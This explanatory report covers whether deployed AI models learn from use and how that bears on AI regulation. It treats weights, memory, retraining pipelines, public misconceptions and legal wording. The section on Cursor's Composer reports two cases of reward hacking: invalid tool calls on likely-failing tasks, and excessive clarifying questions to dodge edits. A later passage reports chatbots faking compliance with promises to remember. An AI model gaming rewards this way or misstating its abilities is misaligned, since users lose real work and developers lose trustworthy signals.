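# How mistaken beliefs about whether deployed AI models learn from use shape AI regulation

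## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from use?

An AI model learns from use when data from its operation change the model, either immediately or after a delay. The language models behind most chatbots do not do this while in service. The developer trains a model, releases it, and runs the same model for everyone until a new version replaces it. Some other systems do update from use. A chatbot's behavior can also change while its model stays the same.

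These differences matter to regulators because much of AI oversight is based on testing a system at one moment. A developer, an auditor or a public authority runs the test, and others then rely on the result for months or years. How long the result stays valid depends on what changes after the test.

### Weights, training and inference

A machine-learning model is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The running example in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It multiplies the number of approving words in a review by one weight and the number of disapproving words by another, then turns the total into the probability that the review is positive. A large language model does a far more complicated calculation with billions of weights, but it also produces probabilities, one for each possible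 next word given the text so far.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer gives the model an example with a known right answer, and a program measures the error in the model's output and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. During inference, when the deployed model is in use, the computer reads the weights to turn an input into an output but does not change them.

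One update is short enough to work by hand. Take a model with a single weight w, a single input x, and a true label y that is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Its prediction is

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)),

the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Start with w = 0 and x = 1. The prediction is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50, even odds. Suppose the true label is 1. For this kind of model the slope of the error with respect to the weight is (ŷ − y)x, which here is (0.50 − 1) × 1 = −0.50. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller error. Training moves the weight against the slope, by a fraction called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1,

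w = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.50) = 0.05.

Given x = 1 again, the model now predicts about 0.51, so it has learned a little. The steps are deliberately small because large ones overshoot. Jurafsky and Martin work through the same step with two word counts and a constant term, and three numbers change at once, from 0 to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The new values contain no record of the old ones or of which example changed them. Restoring the old model requires a saved copy, or a record good enough to rebuild one.

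If w stays at 0.05 and the input changes from 1 to 10, the prediction rises to 0.62, a much bigger change than the training step produced. When the input goes back to 1, the prediction drops back to 0.51.

Adding a sentence to a chatbot conversation works like the second change. The sentence becomes part of the context, which is the text the model receives with a request. Someone who types "I'm vegetarian" before asking for a recipe gets a different recipe because the model received a different input. Deleting the sentence removes the effect. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the problem that a user's correction can improve a reply while the correction is in the context, but the model does not keep the improvement once the correction is removed.

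### Five ways a deployed system can change

Besides its weights, a deployed system usually has standing instructions from the company that runs it, often a store of documents or notes, and sometimes a pipeline that feeds usage data back into training. Its behaviour can therefore change in five ways.

| Route | Do the weights change? | Who decides? | How fast? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
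| Context within a session | No | The user, and whoever writes the standing instructions | At once | Start a new session or restore the old instructions |
| Stored memory or retrieved documents | No | The operator designs the store; users, staff or the model's own output fill it | From the next request that draws on the entry | Delete the entry, if someone can find it |
| Versioned update trained on collected logs | Yes | The developer, release by release | Usually months | Go back to the previous version |
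| Frequent retraining on live feedback | Yes | The developer sets up the pipeline and its tests; user reactions steer it | Hours to a day | Go back to a saved checkpoint |
| Update after each interaction | Yes | The developer picks the learning rule beforehand; each user supplies the data | Seconds | Possible only if the system saved copies or logs |

In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Willison (2024) describes a language model as a stateless function. On every turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the model produces a continuation. A new chat includes nothing from earlier ones. Willison had heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot.

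Memory features carry information between conversations without changing the model. The software saves a short note, such as a name or a preference, and adds it to the context of later conversations. Riemer and Peter (2025) write in *AI doesn't really 'learn'* that the information sits in a separate database and the model stays unchanged until someone retrains it.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) suggests that memory can substantially improve a model's performance while its weights stay frozen. The study gave two models 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule into a memory store, which it could search on later attempts. Averaged over the four attempts, the memory raised the success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% for Mistral Large and from 24.8% to 39.7%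 for Claude Sonnet 5. The agent without the memory could already search about 700 policy documents, so the gain came on top of ordinary document retrieval.

With memory switched on, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, when its memory store held little of use, and 48 on the fourth. A tester who measured only the first attempt and identified the system by its weights would have missed this improvement. When the researchers gave Mistral Large the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, its success rate went to 28.9%, so a good part of what the system had "learned" could be moved between models as a text file. The experiment was somewhat favorable to memory, since all three researchers work for the company behind the memory system, the tasks repeated, and the corrections were always right. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a system can change a lot while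 its weights stay fixed.

The other three routes do change the weights. In a versioned update, the developer collects data over some period, trains new weights away from live use, and releases them as an identifiable version. OpenAI lists information from its users as one of the three main sources it uses to develop its models, and counts improvement after deployment as a stage of development. So a conversation held today may affect a model released much later, as a tiny part of its training data. This is a delayed form of learning from use, and it gives the developer an obvious point at which to test the new version before anyone uses it.

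*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a developer deploys a model, collects records of its interactions, uses them to train the model on a server, and redeploys it. The improved model then generates the next batch of data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing new weights for a commercial model as often as every five hours. Each cycle still produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment, which can be tested before release. But more frequent retraining leaves less time for testing, and each test result describes the deployed model for a shorter period.

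Frequent retraining can improve a model at first and later make it worse. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every simulated night on the day's work, for up to a simulated year. When the model selected which attempts to learn from, its performance rose and then declined. A test during the weeks when it performed well would have been a poor guide to its later performance.

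### Online and continual learning

Updating a model after each interaction is the purest case of online learning, which means updating weights repeatedly as new data arrive while the system stays in service. "Online" does not refer to the internet here, and in other uses it does not imply that the system is in service. Jurafsky and Martin use "online algorithm" for any procedure that processes its data one example at a time instead of waiting to see all of it. A developer can run such an algorithm entirely before release and then ship a model that never changes again. The distinction that matters for oversight is whether the updates reach a model that people are already using.

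*Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026) describes a small working example of a model that learns from use. The base model, with about 1.5 billion weights, stayed frozen, and the server trained only an adapter, a set of roughly a million extra weights attached to it. The server took one training step after each answer, so the next request used the updated adapter. Six requests, each with a 64-token answer (a token is a word or part of one), took 77 seconds including the updates. Sending the text to a separate machine for training and fetching the new adapter back raised the total to 114 seconds. Derehag was measuring the time required, and left open whether such updates would teach an assistant anything useful.

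Part of the saving came from writing less data. The separate trainer wrote a log of each exchange and a checkpoint after every update, while the online server wrote neither. Derehag notes that a service that needs to recover after every update would still have to write them. An online update can therefore be undone in principle, but only if someone decides beforehand to save the data needed to undo it.

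Another approach makes the update removable. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that the usual ways of writing new knowledge into a released model's weights produce a different file from the one covered by the test reports and sign-offs. Many released models store each weight as a rounded number, so their method shifts weights by amounts small enough to leave the rounded values unchanged. It keeps these shifts in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the released model exactly.

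The model with the shifts added is a different function from the one that was released, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original's test results apply to it. A regulator could order a return to the approved version and know that it had happened, but would still have no evidence about how the updated version behaves.

Continual learning is the wider field of research on training a model with new data over time without losing what it learned before. An update that helps a model with a new task can overwrite what it learned from an old one. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task after five later updates. Mixing samples of the earlier material into each later update raised that figure to 84.8%.

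A reader can't reliably tell from the phrase "continual learning" in a product description whether the model's weights change. Tablan and colleagues use it for an agent whose weights never change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, contrasts "continual machine learning" with a locked model in its digital-health glossary and gives "adaptive model" as a synonym.

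### Two opposite errors

The first error is the belief that every conversation teaches the model. Willison quotes an engineer at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, who says that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file and that it is "immutable once loaded". The error is natural because people learn from what others tell them, chatbots imitate people, and the industry calls building a model "learning".

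People have good reason to be careful about what they type into a chatbot, because providers may keep logs, logs can leak, and some logs are used to train later versions. These risks are different from the mistaken fear that a secret told to the model this morning will turn up in a stranger's chat this afternoon, and they call for different rules, mostly about storage, consent and the selection of training data. Willison worried that lawmakers who believed models instantly memorize what users type would support measures against imaginary risks and miss the real ones.

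The second error is the belief that a deployed system stays the same after testing. Correcting the first error can lead to this one, because someone who hears that the weights are frozen may conclude that the product is frozen too. That conclusion is false for a system that retrains on live feedback. It can also be false for a system with fixed weights, as the bank-task experiment showed, because memory, documents and instructions change what the model receives.

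Someone who wrongly believes that a deployed model learns from use may demand safeguards against learning that is not happening, while someone who wrongly believes that it does not learn may keep trusting a test result after the tested system has changed. The same person can make both errors, about different products or even about the same one.

### What "locked" covers

The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A simple classifier that meets the second condition also meets the first. A language model can meet the second without the first, because most chatbots pick each word partly at random from the probabilities the model assigns. Two people can therefore put the same question to the same unchanged model and get different answers. Kongsilp's models ran with this randomness on during their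 daytime work and off during their exams. The workable meaning of "locked", "frozen" or "static" is therefore that the model's weights do not change between releases.

A system's performance can still drift, or change gradually, because of the model, its inputs or the world. The FDA's entry on data drift covers the inputs, and its medical examples include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and how clinics collect data.

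A model's overall accuracy can fall even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose, hypothetically, that a locked diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients under fifty and 70% of older ones. At a hospital where 80% of patients are under fifty, it is right 90% of the time overall. If the hospital's patient population ages until the two groups are equal in size, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although the model's weights and its accuracy within each group are the same as before. Rerunning the original test would still give 90%, because the test set has the old mix of ages. The hospital wouldees the fall only in results from current patients.

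The world can also change the right answer to an unchanged question, which is why Riemer and Peter describe language models as stuck in time. A model that named a country's president correctly on release will name the wrong one once a successor takes office. In a locked model, every cause of drift lies outside the weights. If the weights also update from use, a fall in accuracy may come from changes in the patients, the world or the weights themselves, and investigators need saved copies of the earlier weights to tell which.

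## Which deployed AI systems change through use today?

The main chatbots, the AI products most people have in mind, keep the same weights between releases, so the belief that they learn from each conversation is wrong. That belief is closer to the truth for some less visible products. One company can retrain its coding assistant on users' reactions several times a day, recommendation systems have long updated while in use, and startups now sell frequent retraining to other firms.

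### Chatbots and their memories

Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* describes deployed language models as "largely static", with no knowledge of anything after a fixed date. Google itself runs one of the main chatbots, Gemini. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about the most capable models. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change its weights. The article counts this as a benefit for now, because hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and enough well-meant feedback would probably erase some of its initial training.

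Neither source gives a guarantee about any particular product. A developer can replace a product's weights without changing its name or what the user sees on screen. The description "fixed between releases" is therefore only as informative as the developer's account of what it released and when.

Conversations can still slowly affect a model's weights, as training data for a later release. Memory features are separate from this process. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, while Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback through a feature called "auto memory".

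Saved memory and training data are separate, so deleting a saved memory does not remove the original conversation from any training data, and a user whose chats never enter training may still have a long memory file. A tester who opens a new account uses the model with an empty memory, unlike someone who has used it daily for two years.

### How much a fixed model can learn from notes

In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice when notes are their only lasting record of it. The test used Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and had 21 objectives to score. Models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. They could keep notes, and they were told that only the final fifth of the games would count.

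In July 2026, practice hardly improved the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed far below an expert human's 20 objectives. The models tried few of the available card decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst, and they kept making the same tactical mistakes. Bad notes were only part of the problem, because the models gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. A more detailed guide later helped more.

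That result no longer holds for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning as a model's best score in the last two games of a ten-game run minus its best score in a two-game run. During an outside audit in the summer, the difference was zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The auditors complained that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, and Epoch AI agrees that the test probably understates what models could learn under better conditions.

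All of this learning happened in text, outside the weights, as in the bank-task experiment. The July article had noted that a system that could learn on the job would be harder to check for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI and has updated the weights of two of its models based on their use. Tab suggests edits while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor first applied their method, which they call "real-time RL", to Tab and then adapted it for Composer. In RL, or reinforcement learning, a model's outputs receive rewards, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely.

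Most reinforcement learning for coding models takes place in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be very close to the real thing, but a simulated programmer is much harder to build, and real-time RL avoids the problem by using the real one. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. A cycle gathers billions of tokens of these interactions.
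2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and users' responses to it supply the data for the next cycle.

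The whole process takes about five hours. The speed helps training because the method works best on data from the same weights it is about to adjust. Older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Many training steps therefore require many releases, so deployment becomes a stage of training.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions given to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or the number of users, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are. The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewards, so they are decent evidence that the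 training loop works as intended but weaker evidence that it produces better code.

The cycle also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and the model succeeds at 20% of a certain kind of hard task. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call in effect scores 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In this illustration, an invalid call now scores −1, so a real attempt is always at least as good.

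The second was harder to spot because programmers do want a model to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it could safely avoid a risky edit by asking a question. The reward did not penalize excessive questions, and the share of responses containing an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

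Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier because the model can exploit any flaw in the chain from data collection to reward. They also argue that real users make it easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model cheats, whereas in a simulation cheating just raises the score. The second point is fair as long as users' displeasure affects the reward. In the tool-call case it did not, because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown the problem.

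Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Agents that work alone for longer will get feedback less often, and each judgment will cover a complete piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions adapted to particular organizations. If it releases them, "Composer" could refer to several sets of weights at once, each changing in response to different people, which would make the system harder to describe as a single product.

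### Recommendation and advertising systems

Online learning suits recommendation systems unusually well. A video app predicts which clip a person will watch, and within minutes the person has watched it or scrolled past. This shows whether the prediction was right without anyone having to label data, and most individual mistakes do little harm. Systems that choose advertisements can learn from clicks in the same way.

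In 2022, before the current debate about chatbots, TikTok's developer ByteDance published the design of a recommender system that learns from use. The system, Monolith, trains on user actions as they arrive and sends updated weights to the machines that serve recommendations while the service keeps running.

Transformer cites social media algorithms as an existing example of AI that learns continuously, but qualifies this with "kind of". The qualification is sensible because a feed can change seconds after a click either because the system has updated its weights or because an unchanged model now has the click as part of its input. Users can't tell which has happened by looking at the feed, and neither can regulators without access to the company's systems.

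### Retraining for other companies

Trajectory, a startup founded by former Apple and Google DeepMind researchers, offers other companies a version of what Cursor built for itself. When Trajectory launched, MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reported that models were being trained further every week and that the company aimed for updates every hour or after every interaction. Its early customers included Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Decagon, which makes customer-service agents. Trajectory has since opened its platform for training models on data from live use, according to TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform*.

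AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Trajectory's chief executive, Ronak Malde, explains how the company's method turns information in the context into changes in the weights. The model first attempts a task. The same model then goes over that attempt with a hint in its context, such as guidance on how to solve the problem. At each word, the hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Training moves the model without the hint toward the probabilities it produced with the hint. If this works, the model behaves afterward as though the hint were still there.

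Each attempt yields far more information than a single reward, which Malde compares to a mark of 87 out of 100 on an essay with no comments. But with this richer signal, models of around 120 billion weights became unstable on tasks with 50 to 100 tool calls. The hinted version kept trying to redirect an attempt that had already gone elsewhere, and the model began to fill its work with words like "wait" and "but".

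A hint can also reveal too much. In one example, a hint gave the answer to a math problem, 000, and the model reasoned backward from it. To prevent this, Trajectory has another model rewrite the hints, so that "the user's login token has expired" becomes advice to inspect the logs. Malde reports that a 120-billion-weight model trained with these and other fixes did better on a set of long office tasks than one trained with reinforcement learning, but gives no scores.

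In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, co-founder Arjun Karanam argues that whether feedback should change a model's weights depends on how widely it applies. If a tool keeps failing in the same way for everyone, the model should learn to use it better. If one user dislikes a feature, or a company has left the stock exchange, that information belongs in the context. Karanam also considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons a poor source of training data, since programmers tend to accept whatever an agent writes and discover much later that it broke something. Edits, undone changes and repeated attempts are more informative. For companies that have promised not to train on their customers' data, Karanam suggests generating artificial data with similar statistical properties.

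Customers keep some control over what they release. According to AI Engineer's company profile *Trajectory*, they choose which data enters training and put each update through their own tests and approval process before it reaches users. A person can manage that once a week. Baseten, which hosts Trajectory's models, points out that most of the checking has to be automatic when updates are hourly, because a new checkpoint failing a technical check becomes an hourly event rather than an occasional delay to a release.

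Even Trajectory does not yet update models after each interaction. In the talk, Malde called the current stage "pseudo-continual learning," in which data arrive through use but training runs in separate batches, after which the company uploads the new model. Malde said a complete real-time system is still far away. Other startups have similar ambitions. The founders of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, imagine everyone having their own model that never stops training.

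### What holds back the largest models

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge that an update can cause. It happens because many pieces of knowledge depend on the same weights. Transformer reports that researchers first saw the effect in tiny models over 35 years ago, and that larger language models might even be more prone to it.

Besides mixing old material into each update, developers can put new knowledge into an adapter. Adapters work well for small changes but, according to the article, are poorly suited to adding a large new skill.

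Cost is another obstacle. A provider saves a lot of money by running many users' requests through one shared copy of the weights, and loses much of that saving if each user has a different copy. If everyone shares a copy that learns, what it learns from one person affects how it responds to everyone else.

Researchers disagree about how hard forgetting is to solve. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that an earlier Google method was probably only "making the model forget a little bit less". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In late October, Google's researchers still described deployed models as static.

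*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, proposes one of the more developed solutions. The model alternates between waking periods, when it takes in new material, and sleeping periods, when it takes in little or none and works on what it already has. Some blocks of its weights change quickly and others slowly. Before the model overwrites a fast block, it adds a small set of new weights to a slower one. It then trains only those new weights until the enlarged model makes nearly the same predictions as before. The older weights stay frozen during this transfer, which protects what they store. The fast block then has room for new material.

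In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice texts, trains separate copies of itself on them, and receives a reward for texts that improved a copy.

The researchers tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage it had studied but could no longer see. It answered 31.9% correctly before studying and 33.4% after ordinary training on the passage. The full sleep method raised this to 48.9%, though the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Most of the gain came from dreaming, in which the model trains on practice texts it has written itself. Without that step, it scored 35.7%. An older method that also trains on self-written texts had already reached 46.7%, so the improvement is modest.

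Results on forgetting were more impressive. Models had to learn, one after the other, to translate two languages missing from their training, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that relied only on its context fell back nearly to its starting level. A version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it had learned each language separately.

These experiments used small models, such as versions of Llama and Qwen with up to 8 billion weights, and are a long way from a commercial chatbot. The design would matter to regulators if commercial chatbots used it, because the model gains weights each time it sleeps, so its size changes as well as its contents. Approval before release also depends on separating training time from test time, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that a continual learner has no such separation.

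*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a way to improve models using records of their interactions in deployment. The method extracts general lessons from the records, then trains the model to behave without those lessons in its context as it would with them, much as Trajectory does with hints. The developer needs the records but no access to the user's computer systems. Models improved over successive rounds and kept their performance on other kinds of task. Extracted lessons worked far better than raw records. However, the tests used text-based games, where success is much easier to define than in an ordinary conversation.

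Ge Liu reported a more radical result in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* in November 2026. Liu gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself. The model worked out where it was failing and edited the weights directly, without the usual training calculations. Its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points, and over eight consecutive sessions accuracy only went up. Smaller models from one family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, which suggests that the ability depends on model size and might be stronger in larger models.

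Liu's method is a laboratory result that no one has put into a product. But it needs only the kind of calculation that a machine already performs when it answers users, so a company could use it without a separate training system. As of early December 2026, no leading chatbot appears to update its weights after each conversation. The reasons now have more to do with engineering, cost and caution than with whether such learning is possible in principle.

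| System | What changes through use | Do the weights change? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Stored conversations, some of which may train a later model | Only with a new release | Release by release |
| ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code's auto memory | Notes that the software adds to the context | No | Whenever the software saves a note |
| Cursor's Composer | The whole model, through rewards based on user reactions | Yes | As often as every five hours |
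| Recommenders of the Monolith type | Predictions of what each person will watch or click | Yes | Continuously, while in service |
| Models that companies retrain with Trajectory | The model, and sometimes its instructions and tools | Yes | About weekly, with hourly updates as a goal |
| Sleep, Online Experiential Learning and self-rewriting | The model, after study, practice or self-editing | Yes | In experiments only |

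## Who believes that AI learns from every use, and has the belief entered the rules?

Nobody knows how many people believe that a chatbot learns from each conversation, because no published survey appears to have asked them directly. Pollsters have asked people how chatbots produce answers, and researchers have interviewed small groups of users about memory and privacy. Their findings show that some people hold the belief, including some with technical training.

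No one seems to have surveyed lawmakers or regulators either, but their drafts and explanatory notes provide some evidence of what they believe. Five prominent texts on AI mention learning or adaptation. Only one, an ethics opinion for American lawyers, looks much like a product of the mistaken belief.

### Polls, interviews and chat logs

The best representative sample comes from the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research, which surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025. They asked respondents what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the survey's public dataset, reports that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and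 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the correct answer.

None of these options is about learning from conversations. A person who pictures a database may think of an encyclopedia that conversations can't change, or of a collection that grows with everything users type. The 45% includes both. The same problem affects *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), in which 52 students explained why chatbots make things up. Some assumed that the model queries an internal database, but the researchers did not ask whether conversations add to it.

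In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), 19 chatbot users described, and sometimes drew, what they thought happened to their text. Eight believed that their input showed whether they were satisfied, and most of them thought the system learned over time to give answers like the well-rated ones. Others thought their input was training data. One participant expected users' conversations to become part of ChatGPT's knowledge base.

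These answers are hard to mark right or wrong because the study's categories do not separate two meanings of "it learns over time." Developers do train later models on conversations and ratings, so the statement is true if it means that the next release learns from current use, but false if it means that the model has already changed for the next user.

Technical knowledge did not always stop people from worrying about the model's memory. Six participants, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model generates a reply word by word. One of them still gave ChatGPT only one or a few sentences at a time when proofreading a paper, for fear that it might remember the whole thing. This makes some sense as a precaution against later training, but it doesn't achieve much because the provider can log every piece.

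O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked at what people typed instead of asking what they thought. They screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming and found 450, about 4%, in which the user assumed the chatbot could do something it could not. The eight abilities that users wrongly assumed included memory of earlier sessions, web access and running code.

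The 4% is a poor estimate of how many people hold a false belief. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and someone who believes that it learns may never type anything that reveals this. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from a service with no user accounts, where nothing carried over from one session to the next. Today, someone who expects ChatGPT to remember last week's conversation may well be right.

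There is better survey evidence that people don't know how much AI does learn from use. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults found that 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on users' conversations by default. DuckDuckGo markets its own chatbot service as private, so it benefits when people worry about the others, and it did not weight the results. Still, the finding suggests that many people underestimate delayed learning. Some of them may also overestimate immediate learning, since a person can fear that a chatbot will repeat a secret tomorrow without knowing that the company may train on it next year.

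A useful survey question would include a time limit. For example, a pollster could ask, "If you teach a chatbot a word you have just invented, could a stranger's chatbot know it tomorrow? Could it know it in two years?" For the main chatbots, the answers are "no" and "possibly". A respondent who answers "yes" to both wrongly believes that chatbots learn from each use immediately, and one who answers "no" to both overlooks that later models may be trained on users' conversations.

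### What feeds the belief

Chatbots themselves are one source of the belief that AI learns from every use. Riemer and Peter report that many people are surprised to hear that ChatGPT does not learn, and that AI systems often confidently describe themselves as learning systems. Many reports and even academic papers repeat the claim. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, but users have no particular reason to know that.

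A similar problem appears in the programming conversations. When users assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, it explicitly refused in only a minority of cases. In others it added qualifications or pretended to comply. O'Brien and colleagues found that, among the most frequent misconceptions, refusals were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake. A promise to remember something is very easy to fake, so a user who asks for one and is told yes may leave with a stronger false belief than before.

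Memory features make the belief that AI learns from use partly true. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. The feature doesn't change the model's weights, but a common view was that it works by training the core model further. One participant asked whether it took old chats, relabeled them and used them to train the model. Participants who believed this worried that their private information could become a permanent part of a model that everyone uses.

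Other participants made the opposite mistake and thought that memory ended when they closed the chat window. One was nearly right, describing a system that extracts a few points and stores them separately. The study doesn't count how many participants held each view, and its sample is too small and young to support such a count. But it is direct evidence that people can mistake a memory feature for retraining. The two look the same to a user, because either could let the chatbot use on Friday what the user told it on Monday.

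Willison's 2024 warning against trying to teach a chatbot is also partly out of date. It is still right about the model's weights, which don't change during a chat, but it is now bad practical advice for a product with memory. Someone who stopped believing in 2024 that chatbots learn may since have seen one appear to learn.

Privacy notices probably contribute as well. A notice that chats may help "improve the model" can be accurate, but a reader may easily take "the model" to mean the one now answering, when the company means a successor it will release months later. No study seems to have tested how people read these notices. DuckDuckGo's figures suggest that about half the public has not taken in the message, so notices can't be the main cause of the belief.

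Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "LLMs learn from my chats and remember me" and "LLMs are stateless and remember nothing" as two halves of one misconception. People who hold either belief fail to separate the weights, the context and the records that a company keeps outside the model. Lin would replace the question "does the model remember me?" with questions about where a product stores information, how long it keeps it, and who may reuse it under what policy. Lin also argues that researchers and policymakers, like laypeople, can reason from such folk theories, even when they know the technical account. The rules are therefore worth checking for traces of these theories.

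### Where the rules got their wording

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, maintains a definition of AI that many governments draw on. The table shows its wording next to that of four other texts.

| Text | Decisive words | What follows from them |
|---|---|---|
| UK white paper on AI regulation, March 2023 | AI systems are trained "once or continually" | No new legal duty; existing regulators are to apply five general principles |
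| OECD definition of an AI system, November 2023 | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | No direct duty; governments can adopt the definition in their own laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | A system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Helps to decide which products the Act covers |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 7, 2024 | "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" | Courts must consider this ability when they decide whether a product is defective |
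| American Bar Association (ABA) Formal Opinion 512, July 2024 | "self-learning" tools | Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the client's case |

Drafters might mention learning because they wrongly think ordinary AI products learn from use, because they want to cover products that do, now or in the future, or because they copied the phrase from another text. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same clause. Dates help to tell them apart, because a clause written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot come from a misunderstanding of ChatGPT.

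A UK government policy paper of July 2022 named "adaptiveness" and autonomy as AI's two core characteristics. The later white paper renamed the first "adaptivity". In both papers, the term is mainly about training. A trained system follows patterns it found in data, and people often can't see those patterns, so its behavior is hard to explain or predict. A model that a developer trains once and then locks still meets this description, because it covers systems trained "once or continually". Despite its name, the British criterion therefore doesn't assume that AI learns from use.

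The OECD's 2023 revision added the words "after deployment", which refer to change during use. In a post explaining the revision, the OECD gave two examples of systems that continue to evolve: recommenders that adapt to a person's preferences and voice recognition that adapts to a person's voice. The post discusses ChatGPT under a different heading, as a system that acquired its objectives partly from human-written text and partly from human feedback, both during training. It does not present ChatGPT as learning from its users, which is decent evidence that the clause did not come from the mistaken belief that AI learns from every use. The post carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the OECD's official ones.

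The examples don't make clear whether adapting requires a change to a system's weights. A recommender can adapt to someone's taste with or without one, and the OECD's word covers both. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 blurs the term further by including changes in behavior before deployment. It also explains that developers may train systems once, periodically or continually, and that training can produce forms of inference the programmers did not foresee. Both points appear in almost the same words in the British white paper, which is a likely source because the UK is an OECD member. If so, a word that originally described how developers make AI came to describe, in the OECD's definition, what AI does after release.

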